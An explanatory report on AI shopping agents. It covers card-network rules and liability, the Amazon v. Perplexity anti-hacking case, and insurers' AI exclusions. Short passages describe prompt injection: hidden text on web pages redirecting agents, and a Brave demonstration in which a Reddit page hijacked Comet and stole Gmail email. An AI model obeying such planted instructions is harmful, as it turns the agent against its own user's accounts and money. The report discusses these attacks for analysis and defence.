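Card networks sort payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated transaction, the buyer takes part in the checkout and approves that purchase. In a merchant-initiated transaction, the merchant charges a stored card later, as a gym does for monthly fees. FBT Gibbons explains that the merchant must supply a reference number from an earlier payment in which the buyer proved their identity.

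Suppose somebody asks an agent to watch several marketplaces and buy a certain coat when the price falls below $100. Two weeks later, the agent finds it for less than that at a shop the buyer has never used. The buyer is not there to approve the payment, so it doesn't fit the cardholder-initiated class. It doesn't fit the merchant-initiated class either, because the shop did not start the payment and has no earlier payment from the buyer to refer to.

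The usual identity check for online card payments, 3-D Secure, is also designed for human buyers. The shop sends the buyer's bank up to 150 pieces of data, including the device's location, its browser settings and how the person types. If the data looks normal, the bank approves the buyer without interrupting them. Otherwise, it asks for proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a code sent by text message.

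An agent running in a data centre looks suspicious on nearly all of these measures. It has no fingerprint and cannot receive the text message, so the payment times out. The buyer could answer the message themselves, but then the agent could not complete a purchase while they sleep. The Green Sheet (2026), a payments trade magazine, reports that fraud tools already block legitimate agents because the tools look for unusual devices and behaviour.

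A failed check also affects who pays for fraud. A shop that completes 3-D Secure passes the cost of fraud to the buyer's bank, while a shop that accepts an agent's order without it usually pays for the fraud itself. Exceptions already exist for some corporate cards and for later payments that a shop can link to an original approval. FBT Gibbons regards both as workarounds because the industry did not design them for consumers' shopping agents.

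### Visa's rules for agents

Visa's April 2024 rulebook had no section on AI agents in its chapter on issuing cards (Visa, 2024). Its first rules for agents date from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) lists three terms Visa has added to its glossary: an "Agentic Transaction"; an "Agentic Payment Provider", which runs the service that lets people buy through an agent; and an "Agentic Payment Enabler", which connects such providers to Visa's systems.

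Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) goes through the requirements in the edition of 24 October 2026:

- **Identity and consent.** The provider must verify the cardholder's identity and get their consent before it stores a card or acts on an instruction. Every instruction needs an expiry date.
- **Limits.** The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder has set.
- **Token.** The agent must pay with a token from Visa's system instead of the card number.
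- **Records.** The buyer must be able to see an order confirmation for at least 120 days.
- **Repeat orders.** The cardholder must agree to them, and they continue until the cardholder changes or cancels them or they expire.
- **Responsibility.** The cardholder answers for anything the provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves.

Visa can disqualify a provider from its programme, so these rules bind the companies that join. Visa wrote its rulebook for financial institutions, but agent providers become subject to it when they register. According to its developer site, Visa requires approval at each of three stages: a test environment, certification and live payments. Certification checks that the provider's software works properly with Visa's, so it would not reveal that an agent often picks the wrong product.

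The rules do not cover an agent that types its user's card number into a checkout page. The shop might block the agent, but if the sale goes through, Visa treats it like any other online purchase.

### Making cardholders answer for their agents

Visa's rule on responsibility could cost consumers money. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the rule as making the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow's account of the rule agrees with TinyFish's, and both write for companies affected by agent payments.

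Cardholders have not signed Visa's rulebook, so the rule probably applies to them through an acknowledgement of responsibility, which TinyFish lists among Visa's requirements. The rule cannot override consumer law, and Visa does not tell banks how to apply it when a customer disputes a purchase.

The rule also has to fit with Visa's older promise of "zero liability" for unauthorised charges. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), an article from another vendor, reports that Visa has confirmed the promise covers purchases by AI agents. The rule and the promise are compatible if zero liability covers stolen cards and hijacked accounts, while the new rule covers a genuine agent's mistakes. It is less clear what happens when a criminal tricks a genuine agent into buying something.

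The chip-card liability shift usually put the loss on someone who could have prevented it. Visa's rule for agents does this less well. The company that builds an agent can do the most to stop it buying the wrong thing, but Chargeflow finds no network rule that makes that company pay for a chargeback. Customers can still sue the provider for breach of contract, as Goodwin notes, though few will go to court over a small order.

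### What an agent signs and what a shop checks

In October 2025, Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Under the protocol, an agent's provider digitally signs messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it.

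A purchase uses both this protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, which gives agents their payment details. Visa describes the setup on its developer site, and FBT Gibbons describes the three items the agent presents to the shop.

1. **The buyer adds a card.** Visa checks the card details and issues a token for that agent. The buyer sets up a passkey, which they use by unlocking their phone with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
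2. **The buyer gives an instruction.** They confirm with the passkey what the agent may buy. The human identity check therefore happens when the buyer gives the order, which may be days before the agent reaches a checkout.
3. **The agent visits the shop.** It signs its request to the website. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, uses the public key to check that the request comes from an agent Visa has approved.
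4. **The agent identifies its user.** It sends a signed item that links it to the buyer's existing profile, so the shop can recognise a returning customer.
5. **The agent pays.** It retrieves payment details from Visa and sends the shop a signed "hash" of them, a short code calculated from the details. If anyone changes the details on the way, the code no longer matches.
6. **Visa's system checks the limits.** It rejects a purchase that exceeds what the buyer allowed, before the buyer's bank approves the payment. The signed messages remain as evidence if somebody later disputes the purchase.

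These checks can stop an impostor or an agent that breaks a spending limit, but not one that chooses badly. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The agent followed every instruction, but the passenger will probably miss the second flight.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on recording what the buyer agreed to. In its current version, one signed "mandate" covers the details of the purchase and another approves a specific amount. FBT Gibbons considers such signatures a defence against prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page gives the agent new instructions. The signatures would expose a change made after the buyer approved a particular basket, but they help less when the buyer approved a vague instruction in advance, because a manipulated purchase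 may still fit it. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* contrasts a vague instruction, "find me something good", with an order for a named item from a named seller, under $200 and by Friday.

### Binding rules, products and promises

Mastercard's equivalent system, Agent Pay, dates from April 2025. It gives each registered agent its own tokens and lets the buyer control what the agent may buy. By June 2026 Mastercard had enabled it for all its card-issuing banks in Europe. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, so disputes over agents' purchases fall under rules written for stored cards and human buyers. Companies still have to accept Mastercard's conditions to use Agent Pay, but outsiders can see less of them.

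American Express has gone furthest in protecting buyers. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers US credit-card holders when an agent doesn't do what they asked. The agent must have registered with American Express and sent it a verified record of the buyer's request, and the buyer must first try to return the goods if possible. American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. American Express did not say in the announcement whether it or the shop ends up paying.

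Visa and Mastercard have both announced an agent "score". Visa's Agent Score lets a shop check whether agents can use its website, according to Digital Watch's *Visa expands AI and stablecoin tools for programmable commerce* (2026). Mastercard's score estimates the probability that an agent started a given payment. Neither score measures how reliable an agent is. Visa's Agentic Directory, announced alongside its score, lists verified agents and merchants, which helps a shop identify an agent but not assess its judgement.

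| Initiative | Announced | Status in November 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's rules on agent platforms | April 2026 | In force | Providers and enablers that join Visa's programme |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | October 2025 | Available specification | Nobody; shops choose whether to check signatures |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection for several agent protocols | April 2026 | Pilot | Participants only |
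| Visa's Agentic Directory and Agent Score | June 2026 | Products | Nobody |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | Product in use | Companies that join |
| Mastercard's agent score | September 2026 | Testing in the US | Nobody |
| American Express's Agent Purchase Protection | April 2026 | Promise to cardholders | American Express, on its own terms |
| AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a similar record of the buyer's wishes | September 2025 and March 2026 | Joint work at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
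| EMVCo's framework for agent payments | September 2026 | Draft | Nobody |

EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications that card networks share, could eventually bring these schemes together. Its draft adds a common store for records of what buyers approved but does not cover disputes or liability.

Some agent services avoid much of the problem by requiring the buyer to approve each purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The buyer sees the shop, items, price and delivery details and approves them with a check such as Face ID. If an important detail changes, the buyer must approve the purchase again. OpenAI's terms leave refunds and chargebacks to others unless the law requires otherwise.

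### Who pays for the wrong filter?

FBT Gibbons' filter example shows where these arrangements differ. Suppose the right filter costs $30, the agent pays $60 for one that doesn't fit, and the shop refuses to take it back. The shop described the filter correctly and delivered what the agent ordered.

| How the agent paid | Buyer's best route to a refund | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
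| Visa credit card, registered agent | Complain about the goods | Buyer, if the shop defends itself with good records; otherwise the shop |
| Credit card number typed into the checkout | Deny approving the purchase, or complain about the goods | Shop, unless it can prove the buyer's consent |
| Debit card | Complain about the goods under network rules | Buyer, if the shop defends itself with good records; otherwise the shop |
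| American Express credit card, registered agent | Agent Purchase Protection | American Express or the shop |
| Stablecoin through x402 | Ask the shop or the agent's provider for a refund | Buyer |

With a credit card, the buyer could first claim that they never authorised the purchase. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, counts a purchase as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A buyer who gave the agent a card and told it to buy a filter would struggle to show that the agent had no authority. Visa's rule on responsibility also supports treating the purchase as authorised. If the buyer's bank accepted the claim, the bank would typically bear the loss on a correctly authenticated token payment, and the shop would bear it if the agent had typed in the card number.

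The buyer could instead complain about the goods. Regulation Z allows disputes over goods that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver "as agreed". Visa has a similar dispute category for goods that are not as described. The shop has a good defence because it delivered the filter it agreed to sell, but assembling the evidence may cost more than $60 in staff time. Goodwin expects buyers who simply regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem, and merchants to bear the loss in practice.

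If the buyer had set a $40 spending limit, Visa's system should have refused the payment. But the limit would not have stopped the agent from buying the wrong filter for $35.

### The gap in Regulation E

Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Under the regulator's official interpretation, a consumer who gives a card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, is liable if that person exceeds their permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. If the same rule covers AI agents, the filter purchase was authorised and the Act's caps on losses do not apply.

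This made sense in 1978 for a careless relative, whom the cardholder knew and could ask for the money. An AI agent may act for millions of people, and they can't easily judge how it will interpret an instruction. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh points out that the law has no category for a shopper who asked for something cheap and got something expensive. She heads agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment processor, and argues for liability rules that don't leave merchants with an undue share of the cost.

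Card networks narrow this gap in practice by voluntarily giving debit-card users the right to dispute faulty or misdescribed goods, so the filter's buyer can still try to dispute the purchase. Regulators have not yet applied either regulation to AI agents. A court might decide that an agent that ignored a clear instruction had no authority to buy, or that the interpretation about relatives and co-workers does not extend to software.

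Businesses have less protection. State law generally binds a business to a wire transfer or other commercial payment order if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody at the company authorised the payment. A firm whose AI purchasing agent can pass the bank's checks could therefore be bound by payments that nobody at the firm approved.

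### Paying without a card network

None of the networks' rules apply when an agent pays through Coinbase's x402 protocol. A website answers the agent's request with a demand for payment. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, the payment settles at once, and the website supplies what the agent asked for. The payment involves no bank with a duty to hear disputes.

If the filter's buyer had paid this way, they would have had no chargeback rights and, by default, no protection under Regulation E. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze coins, but FBT Gibbons notes that most require a request from a court or government agency. The shop could choose to refund the money, and the buyer might have a claim against the agent's provider, but the buyer would not have the routine refund process that card users have.

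Shops have a reason to prefer x402 because buyers cannot reverse payments. For the same reason, buyers may want to avoid it, at least for anything that might arrive broken or turn out to be wrong. The protocol makes more sense when an agent buys small amounts of data or computing time, where a bad purchase costs almost nothing. Visa said in October 2025 that it planned to make the Trusted Agent Protocol work with x402, so it is not treating x402 only as a rival.

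### How much agents actually buy

Agent payments had begun by late 2026, but public evidence suggests they were still few. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end agent payment within regulated banking. In July, Visa announced live purchases by agents from independent European shops, all secured with passkeys. TinyFish counts more than 30 banks and other card issuers in Visa's programme, but only four merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com.

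These announcements give the number of participants but not the number of payments. Visa also reported that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites rose 4,700% in the year to October 2025, but that figure measures visits, and an agent may visit a site just to compare prices.

AI agents can bypass the card networks by paying through the x402 protocol, but so far they have hardly used it. Particle News' *Visa debuts Intelligent Commerce Connect for AI agent payments* (2026) reports that x402 handled about $24 million over 30 days in spring 2026, which would come to about $290 million a year. Visa cards carried about $13 trillion of payments in the company's 2024 financial year, roughly 45,000 times as much.

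Consumers are divided about letting AI agents pay for them. In a survey of 2,065 US adults for Visa in May 2026, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. Worldpay found that 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern. The two surveys' questions differ, and people don't need to trust an agent much to be willing to try it if their bank will refund a mistake.

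### What was still unsettled in November 2026

Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for an agent's mistake. The buyer's bank must file the filter case under an existing category, such as fraud or goods not as described, and that choice determines what evidence the shop needs. TinyFish points out that the dispute file has no place to record how the agent interpreted its instruction. A signed mandate can prove that the buyer asked for "a filter for my fridge", but it doesn't show why the agent chose this one.

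Visa has changed one rule of evidence in merchants' favour. A shop can defeat some claims of fraud by showing that the same customer made earlier purchases without disputing them. Since 24 October 2026, purchases from other shops can count too. This helps when an agent buys from a shop its user hasn't bought from before, although the shop still needs matching data such as a device or login.

According to Chargeflow (2026), no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK in November 2026 was written for purchases by AI agents. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose when an agent must ask for confirmation, but would not determine who pays for a chargeback.

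Visa counts disputes over agents' purchases towards the same 1.5% threshold as any others. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, buyers dispute 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders. If agents placed a fifth of the shop's orders and buyers disputed 6% of those, the overall rate would rise to 1.68% (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6%). The 6% is a guess, because no public source gives the real dispute rate for agents' orders. The threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, but a large shop close to 1.5% could protect itself by turning agents away.

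## Can websites and platforms decide which AI agents get in?

A shop that wants to turn agents away first has to recognise them, which is easy when an agent identifies itself but hard when it works inside a customer's own browser with the customer's login. In 2025 Amazon tried to block a browser agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The lawsuit that followed became the first test in a US appeals court of whether anti-hacking law supports such a refusal.

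### What a website can do by itself

A website can set conditions for AI agents in its terms of service. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and forbid them from getting around its blocks. Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but visitors can ignore it.

A site can block AI agents without anyone else's agreement. It can limit how fast a visitor requests pages, set a puzzle that people solve more easily than software, or refuse connections from data centres. It can also check the "user agent string", a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser. Perplexity's browser, Comet, sent the same string as Google Chrome, which Amazon called a disguise.

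Passing as Chrome is common, according to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla technologist. The smaller browsers Vivaldi and Brave also mostly do it, because sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's own user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself, mentions Mozilla and Safari for similar historical reasons. Any software can send any string, so a site can't rely on it to identify an agent.

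A browser agent also gets past most other blocks because it uses the customer's home connection, sends the customer's login cookies, and clicks the same buttons the customer would. A site could look for unusually fast or regular behaviour, but a strict filter would also stop some human customers.

### How an agent can prove who runs it

Web Bot Auth replaces the browser's unverified name with a digital signature. Cloudflare, the company that helped Visa develop its Trusted Agent Protocol, proposed the method in May 2025, and the IETF later set up a working group to standardise it. Visa's protocol builds on it. A signed visit works as follows:

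1. **The operator publishes a key.** The company that runs the agent puts its public key at a standard address on its own website and keeps the matching secret key.
2. **The agent signs its request.** It states where to find the public key and when the signature expires. The signature also covers the name of the site the agent is visiting, so a thief can't reuse it on another site.
3. **The site checks the signature.** The site, or Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key to do this.
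4. **The site applies its own rule.** It can admit the agent, restrict it to certain pages or turn it away.

Cloudflare filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, so its support can quickly make this system important. In August 2025 it created a category of "signed agents" that its customers can allow or block, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first to join. Cloudflare decides which agents to list. That month it also removed Perplexity's web crawler from its list of verified bots, alleging that Perplexity had disguised some of its crawling. Perplexity disputed the allegation.

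As with Visa's protocol, a valid signature identifies an agent's operator but does not show that the agent is safe. The method also works only for agents that choose to sign. A site that refused all unsigned visitors would lose nearly all of its human customers, because their browsers don't sign anything.

### Directories run by AI companies

A shop can also let agents in on its own terms by offering a tool that lets an AI system search its catalogue or place an order. AI companies list such tools in directories and set the conditions for inclusion, much as Apple does for apps.

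When OpenAI opened its ChatGPT app directory to submissions in December 2025, it required developers to verify their identity, publish a privacy policy and collect no more data than they needed. They also had to label whether each action only read information or could change or delete something. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its directory required similar labels and barred tools that moved money.

The labels are useful for safety because an AI system can use them to ask its user for confirmation before a destructive action. But many tools run on the developer's own servers, so developers can change them after approval, a problem Apple and Google also face. The directories also give their operators less control than Apple's store gives Apple, because both operators let at least some users connect unlisted tools themselves.

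### How Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer said that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing users' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. According to the letter, Perplexity stopped when Amazon objected, and agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

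Perplexity then released Comet, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon noticed the Assistant in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked it. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version that got around the block.

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and it lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Amazon argued that Comet was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission.

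On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to win because the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's own. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the precedent, a 2016 case in which Facebook users willingly gave their login details to the company Power Ventures. The appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

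Perplexity appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused the injunction before it could take effect on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

### The Ninth Circuit's answer: the user goes in

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Their decision depended on how the Assistant communicates. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends information about the page and the customer's request to Perplexity's servers. Those servers reply with the next step, such as a button to click, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

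The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read to mean a person. They regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced, so the customer was the person who accessed Amazon's site. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The California statute defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained it, so Amazon's second claim was likely to fail too.

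The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, its customers might be criminals for helping it. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court saw the claim that the Assistant might miss the best price or product as weak and abstract, and was unconvinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns.

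Amazon's lawyer had argued that the customer could not be acting alone, because the shopping stops without a connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the customer's computer, so the agent would work offline from Perplexity. Amazon would presumably object just as much. The post also points out that a company could send a browser commands its user never requested, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer. The traffic's route is therefore a poor guide to who is in control.

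The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A company that exercises more control over its agent, or whose servers contact the website directly, might still be liable. The decision also addressed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed, so it was not a final verdict.

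On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool, Comet, "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The refusal left Comet free to shop on Amazon while the lawsuit continued in the lower court.

### The claims Amazon has left

The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Lawyers commenting on the case have suggested several other claims, but the appeals court did not rule on any of them.

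| Possible claim against Perplexity | What Amazon would have to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Perplexity agreed to Amazon's terms and broke them | The terms on agents bind Amazon's users |
| Interference with contract | Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their agreements with Amazon | Customers chose the tool themselves |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property) | The agent's visits impaired Amazon's computers | One customer's shopping adds little load |
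| Breaking a technical lock, under US copyright law | Comet bypassed a measure that protects copyrighted work | Amazon's block was aimed at shopping, not copying |

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided on the CFAA with hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that a lower court then found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ.

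Amazon may find this harder to repeat. *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Amazon's terms cover users who deploy an agent, not the company that supplies it. Perplexity managed Amazon accounts in 2024, so it may once have accepted Amazon's terms, but Comet used different accounts.

Amazon could enforce its terms against the customers instead. It could close their accounts without going to court, but it would lose their business, and many would not know they had broken a rule. Suing them would be even less attractive. But an older case suggests that the software's supplier may still be liable. In comments on McCarthy's post, the blog's host, Eric Goldman, recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats, even though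 the brokers seem to have run it themselves.

### A reward for agents that are hard to see

Before the ruling, a platform could threaten an agent's maker with an anti-hacking lawsuit after a single warning letter. In the states the Ninth Circuit covers, that threat is now much weaker against agents built like Comet. Platforms have to rely more on technical barriers, which take a lot of work to maintain. Kaba complained that Amazon had to investigate Comet's activity and build a block, then repeat the work when Perplexity got around it.

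Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to give companies a strong incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. An agent that browses from its maker's servers is easier for a website to recognise, but it exposes the maker to more legal risk because those servers contact the site directly. The law in these states therefore favours the design that is harder for websites to detect. This could make Web Bot Auth less appealing, unless sites offer signed agents benefits such as fewer interruptions at checkout.

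### Security, advertising and the customer's choice

Amazon's security argument has some basis. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave in which someone asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained hidden instructions. The attack took over the person's Perplexity account and stole email from their Gmail. A similar attack could make an agent use the victim's Amazon account to order goods for a thief. If Amazon knew that an agent was placing the order, it could ask the customer to confirm.

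But an attacker could also hide instructions in a product photo on Amazon's own site, and Amazon is well placed to check those photos. According to the same post, ordinary card fraud is probably easier than such attacks, and all browsers have security flaws. In its letter, Amazon cited published research on Comet's weaknesses but described no attack on an Amazon customer.

Amazon also says that agents make shopping worse. For example, Comet doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. But a customer who dislikes how an agent shops can stop using it. In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which it said respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, whereas Comet uses an account that Amazon has already given the customer.

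Perplexity gave a less flattering explanation, saying in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Sellers pay Amazon to place sponsored products high in its search results, and an agent can skip those listings. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF filed with Mozilla and others, adds that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which does not compare prices with other shops. EFF cites an estimate that weakening airfare comparison services cost US consumers $7.3 billion a year.

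Civil liberties groups were also worried about journalists and researchers who use automated tools. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would expose them to prosecution for doing so. EFF's examples include a study that sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts and found that they accepted guests with distinctively African American names 16% less often. If platforms could legally forbid such tools, they could stop outsiders from checking their conduct.

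These arguments are strong against letting platforms exclude any tool for any reason, but weaker against requiring agents to identify themselves, since a customer can choose an agent and still let the shop know about it. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself, but it had also asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether, so if Comet had identified itself, Amazon would probably have blocked it. User choice is also a poor defence when an agent harms other customers, as ticket-buying software does when it buys all the tickets before fans can log in.

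### Certification as a limit on the platform's veto

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, July 2026) uses an economic model to look for a position between these two. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use the holder's existing privileges. The holder must be able to withdraw that authority, and the software must act as the holder's representative and stay within the holder's permissions. The right does not cover software that evades security checks or ignores limits on how fast it may send requests.

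The model has three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain, for example by writing instructions, adapting the agent to the site or improving fraud detection. No contract can fully specify these investments. The parties then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each one the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

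A simplified example with invented numbers shows why control over access matters. Suppose automated shopping is worth $90 when the user, the agent's provider and the platform cooperate, and they divide it using the Shapley value, which is based on what each party contributes. If the platform can veto the agent, nothing works without all three, so each receives $30. If the user has a right to use the agent, the user and provider can produce $60 without the platform's cooperation, so they receive $40 each and the platform receives $10.

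Now suppose the provider could improve the agent for $8, adding $18 of value with or without the platform's cooperation. The provider would receive only $6 of that gain under the platform's veto, so it would not invest. With a user right, it would receive $9 and invest. Economists call the first outcome hold-up, in which the provider invests too little because it expects the platform to take part of the return.

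Zhang and Xu find that a user right reduces hold-up but leads the provider to spend too little on safety, because it does not bear all of the costs when an agent's mistakes harm the platform, other users or strangers. Under their third option, "certified delegation", a platform may exclude an agent that fails verifiable standards for authorisation, record-keeping, data use and security, but may not refuse one that meets them merely because it is automated.

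In their simulations, certification can waste less value than either a platform veto or an unconditional user right, though they chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from a real dispute. Platform control does better in the model where privacy or harm to third parties matters most, as it may on a social network. Delegation by users does better where much of the value comes from the agent's ability and the user's effort.

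By Amazon's account, Comet evaded a block and did not identify itself, so the proposal would probably not have protected it. An identified and certified version could have claimed access even if Amazon preferred to sell advertisements. But the proposal depends on certifiers being able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones, which can be hard. Approved scanners under PCI DSS, the card data standard, passed a deliberately flawed shop. A lenient certifier would do more damage under this proposal than under PCI DSS, because platforms would have to admit the agents the certifier approved.

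## Are insurers setting conditions for AI agents or declining to cover them?

Insurers can decide whether to pay when an AI agent causes harm, but they cannot keep it off a website. By the end of 2026, large US insurers had obtained permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few specialists were selling cover for AI systems, sometimes only after testing them.

Several of a company's existing insurance policies could pay for an AI agent's mistake. General liability insurance pays when a business injures people, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a firm's services cost a client money. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind, so the wording neither explicitly includes nor excludes it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. The Artificial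 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced, according to CSIS.

### What the exclusions say

Most US insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the international standards body), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 Verisk published six optional forms that exclude generative AI, for use from January 2026. Three apply to general liability, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of each.

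| Form | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work |

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the forms define generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning model trained on data that can create content or responses, including computer code. Most of today's agents run on such a model. But an agent can also do harm by pressing a button or moving money, and a lawyer could argue that this is different from creating content. Verisk may see this problem too, since it confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI.

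The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a still broader exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and similar policies. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so even a false allegation of AI use may be enough to remove cover. It also excludes claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures, and about the customer's failure to notice that someone else's material was made with AI.

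None of these exclusions requires a company to take precautions. A firm that tests its agent every week loses the same cover as one that never tests its own.

### Permission to exclude and actual exclusions

An exclusion has to go through several steps before it affects anyone:

1. Verisk, or an insurer with its own wording, writes the form.
2. The insurer files it with the regulator in each state where it wants to use it.
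3. The regulator approves the form or lets it take effect.
4. An underwriter attaches it to a particular customer's policy, usually at the yearly renewal.
5. The insurer relies on it to refuse a claim, and a court may have to decide what it means.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that requested exclusions. The approval rate doesn't show much about whether regulators think the exclusions are wise, because state regulators oversee insurers' solvency and treatment of consumers and generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept.

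*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, or about 82 for each of the 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been no such records. But one insurer that files three forms in 40 states can produce 120 records without attaching any of the forms to a policy.

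These records are easy to confuse with policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) appears to base the "thousands" of general liability policies in its headline on the same 2,369 filing records. The number of policies with the exclusion could be much higher or much lower.

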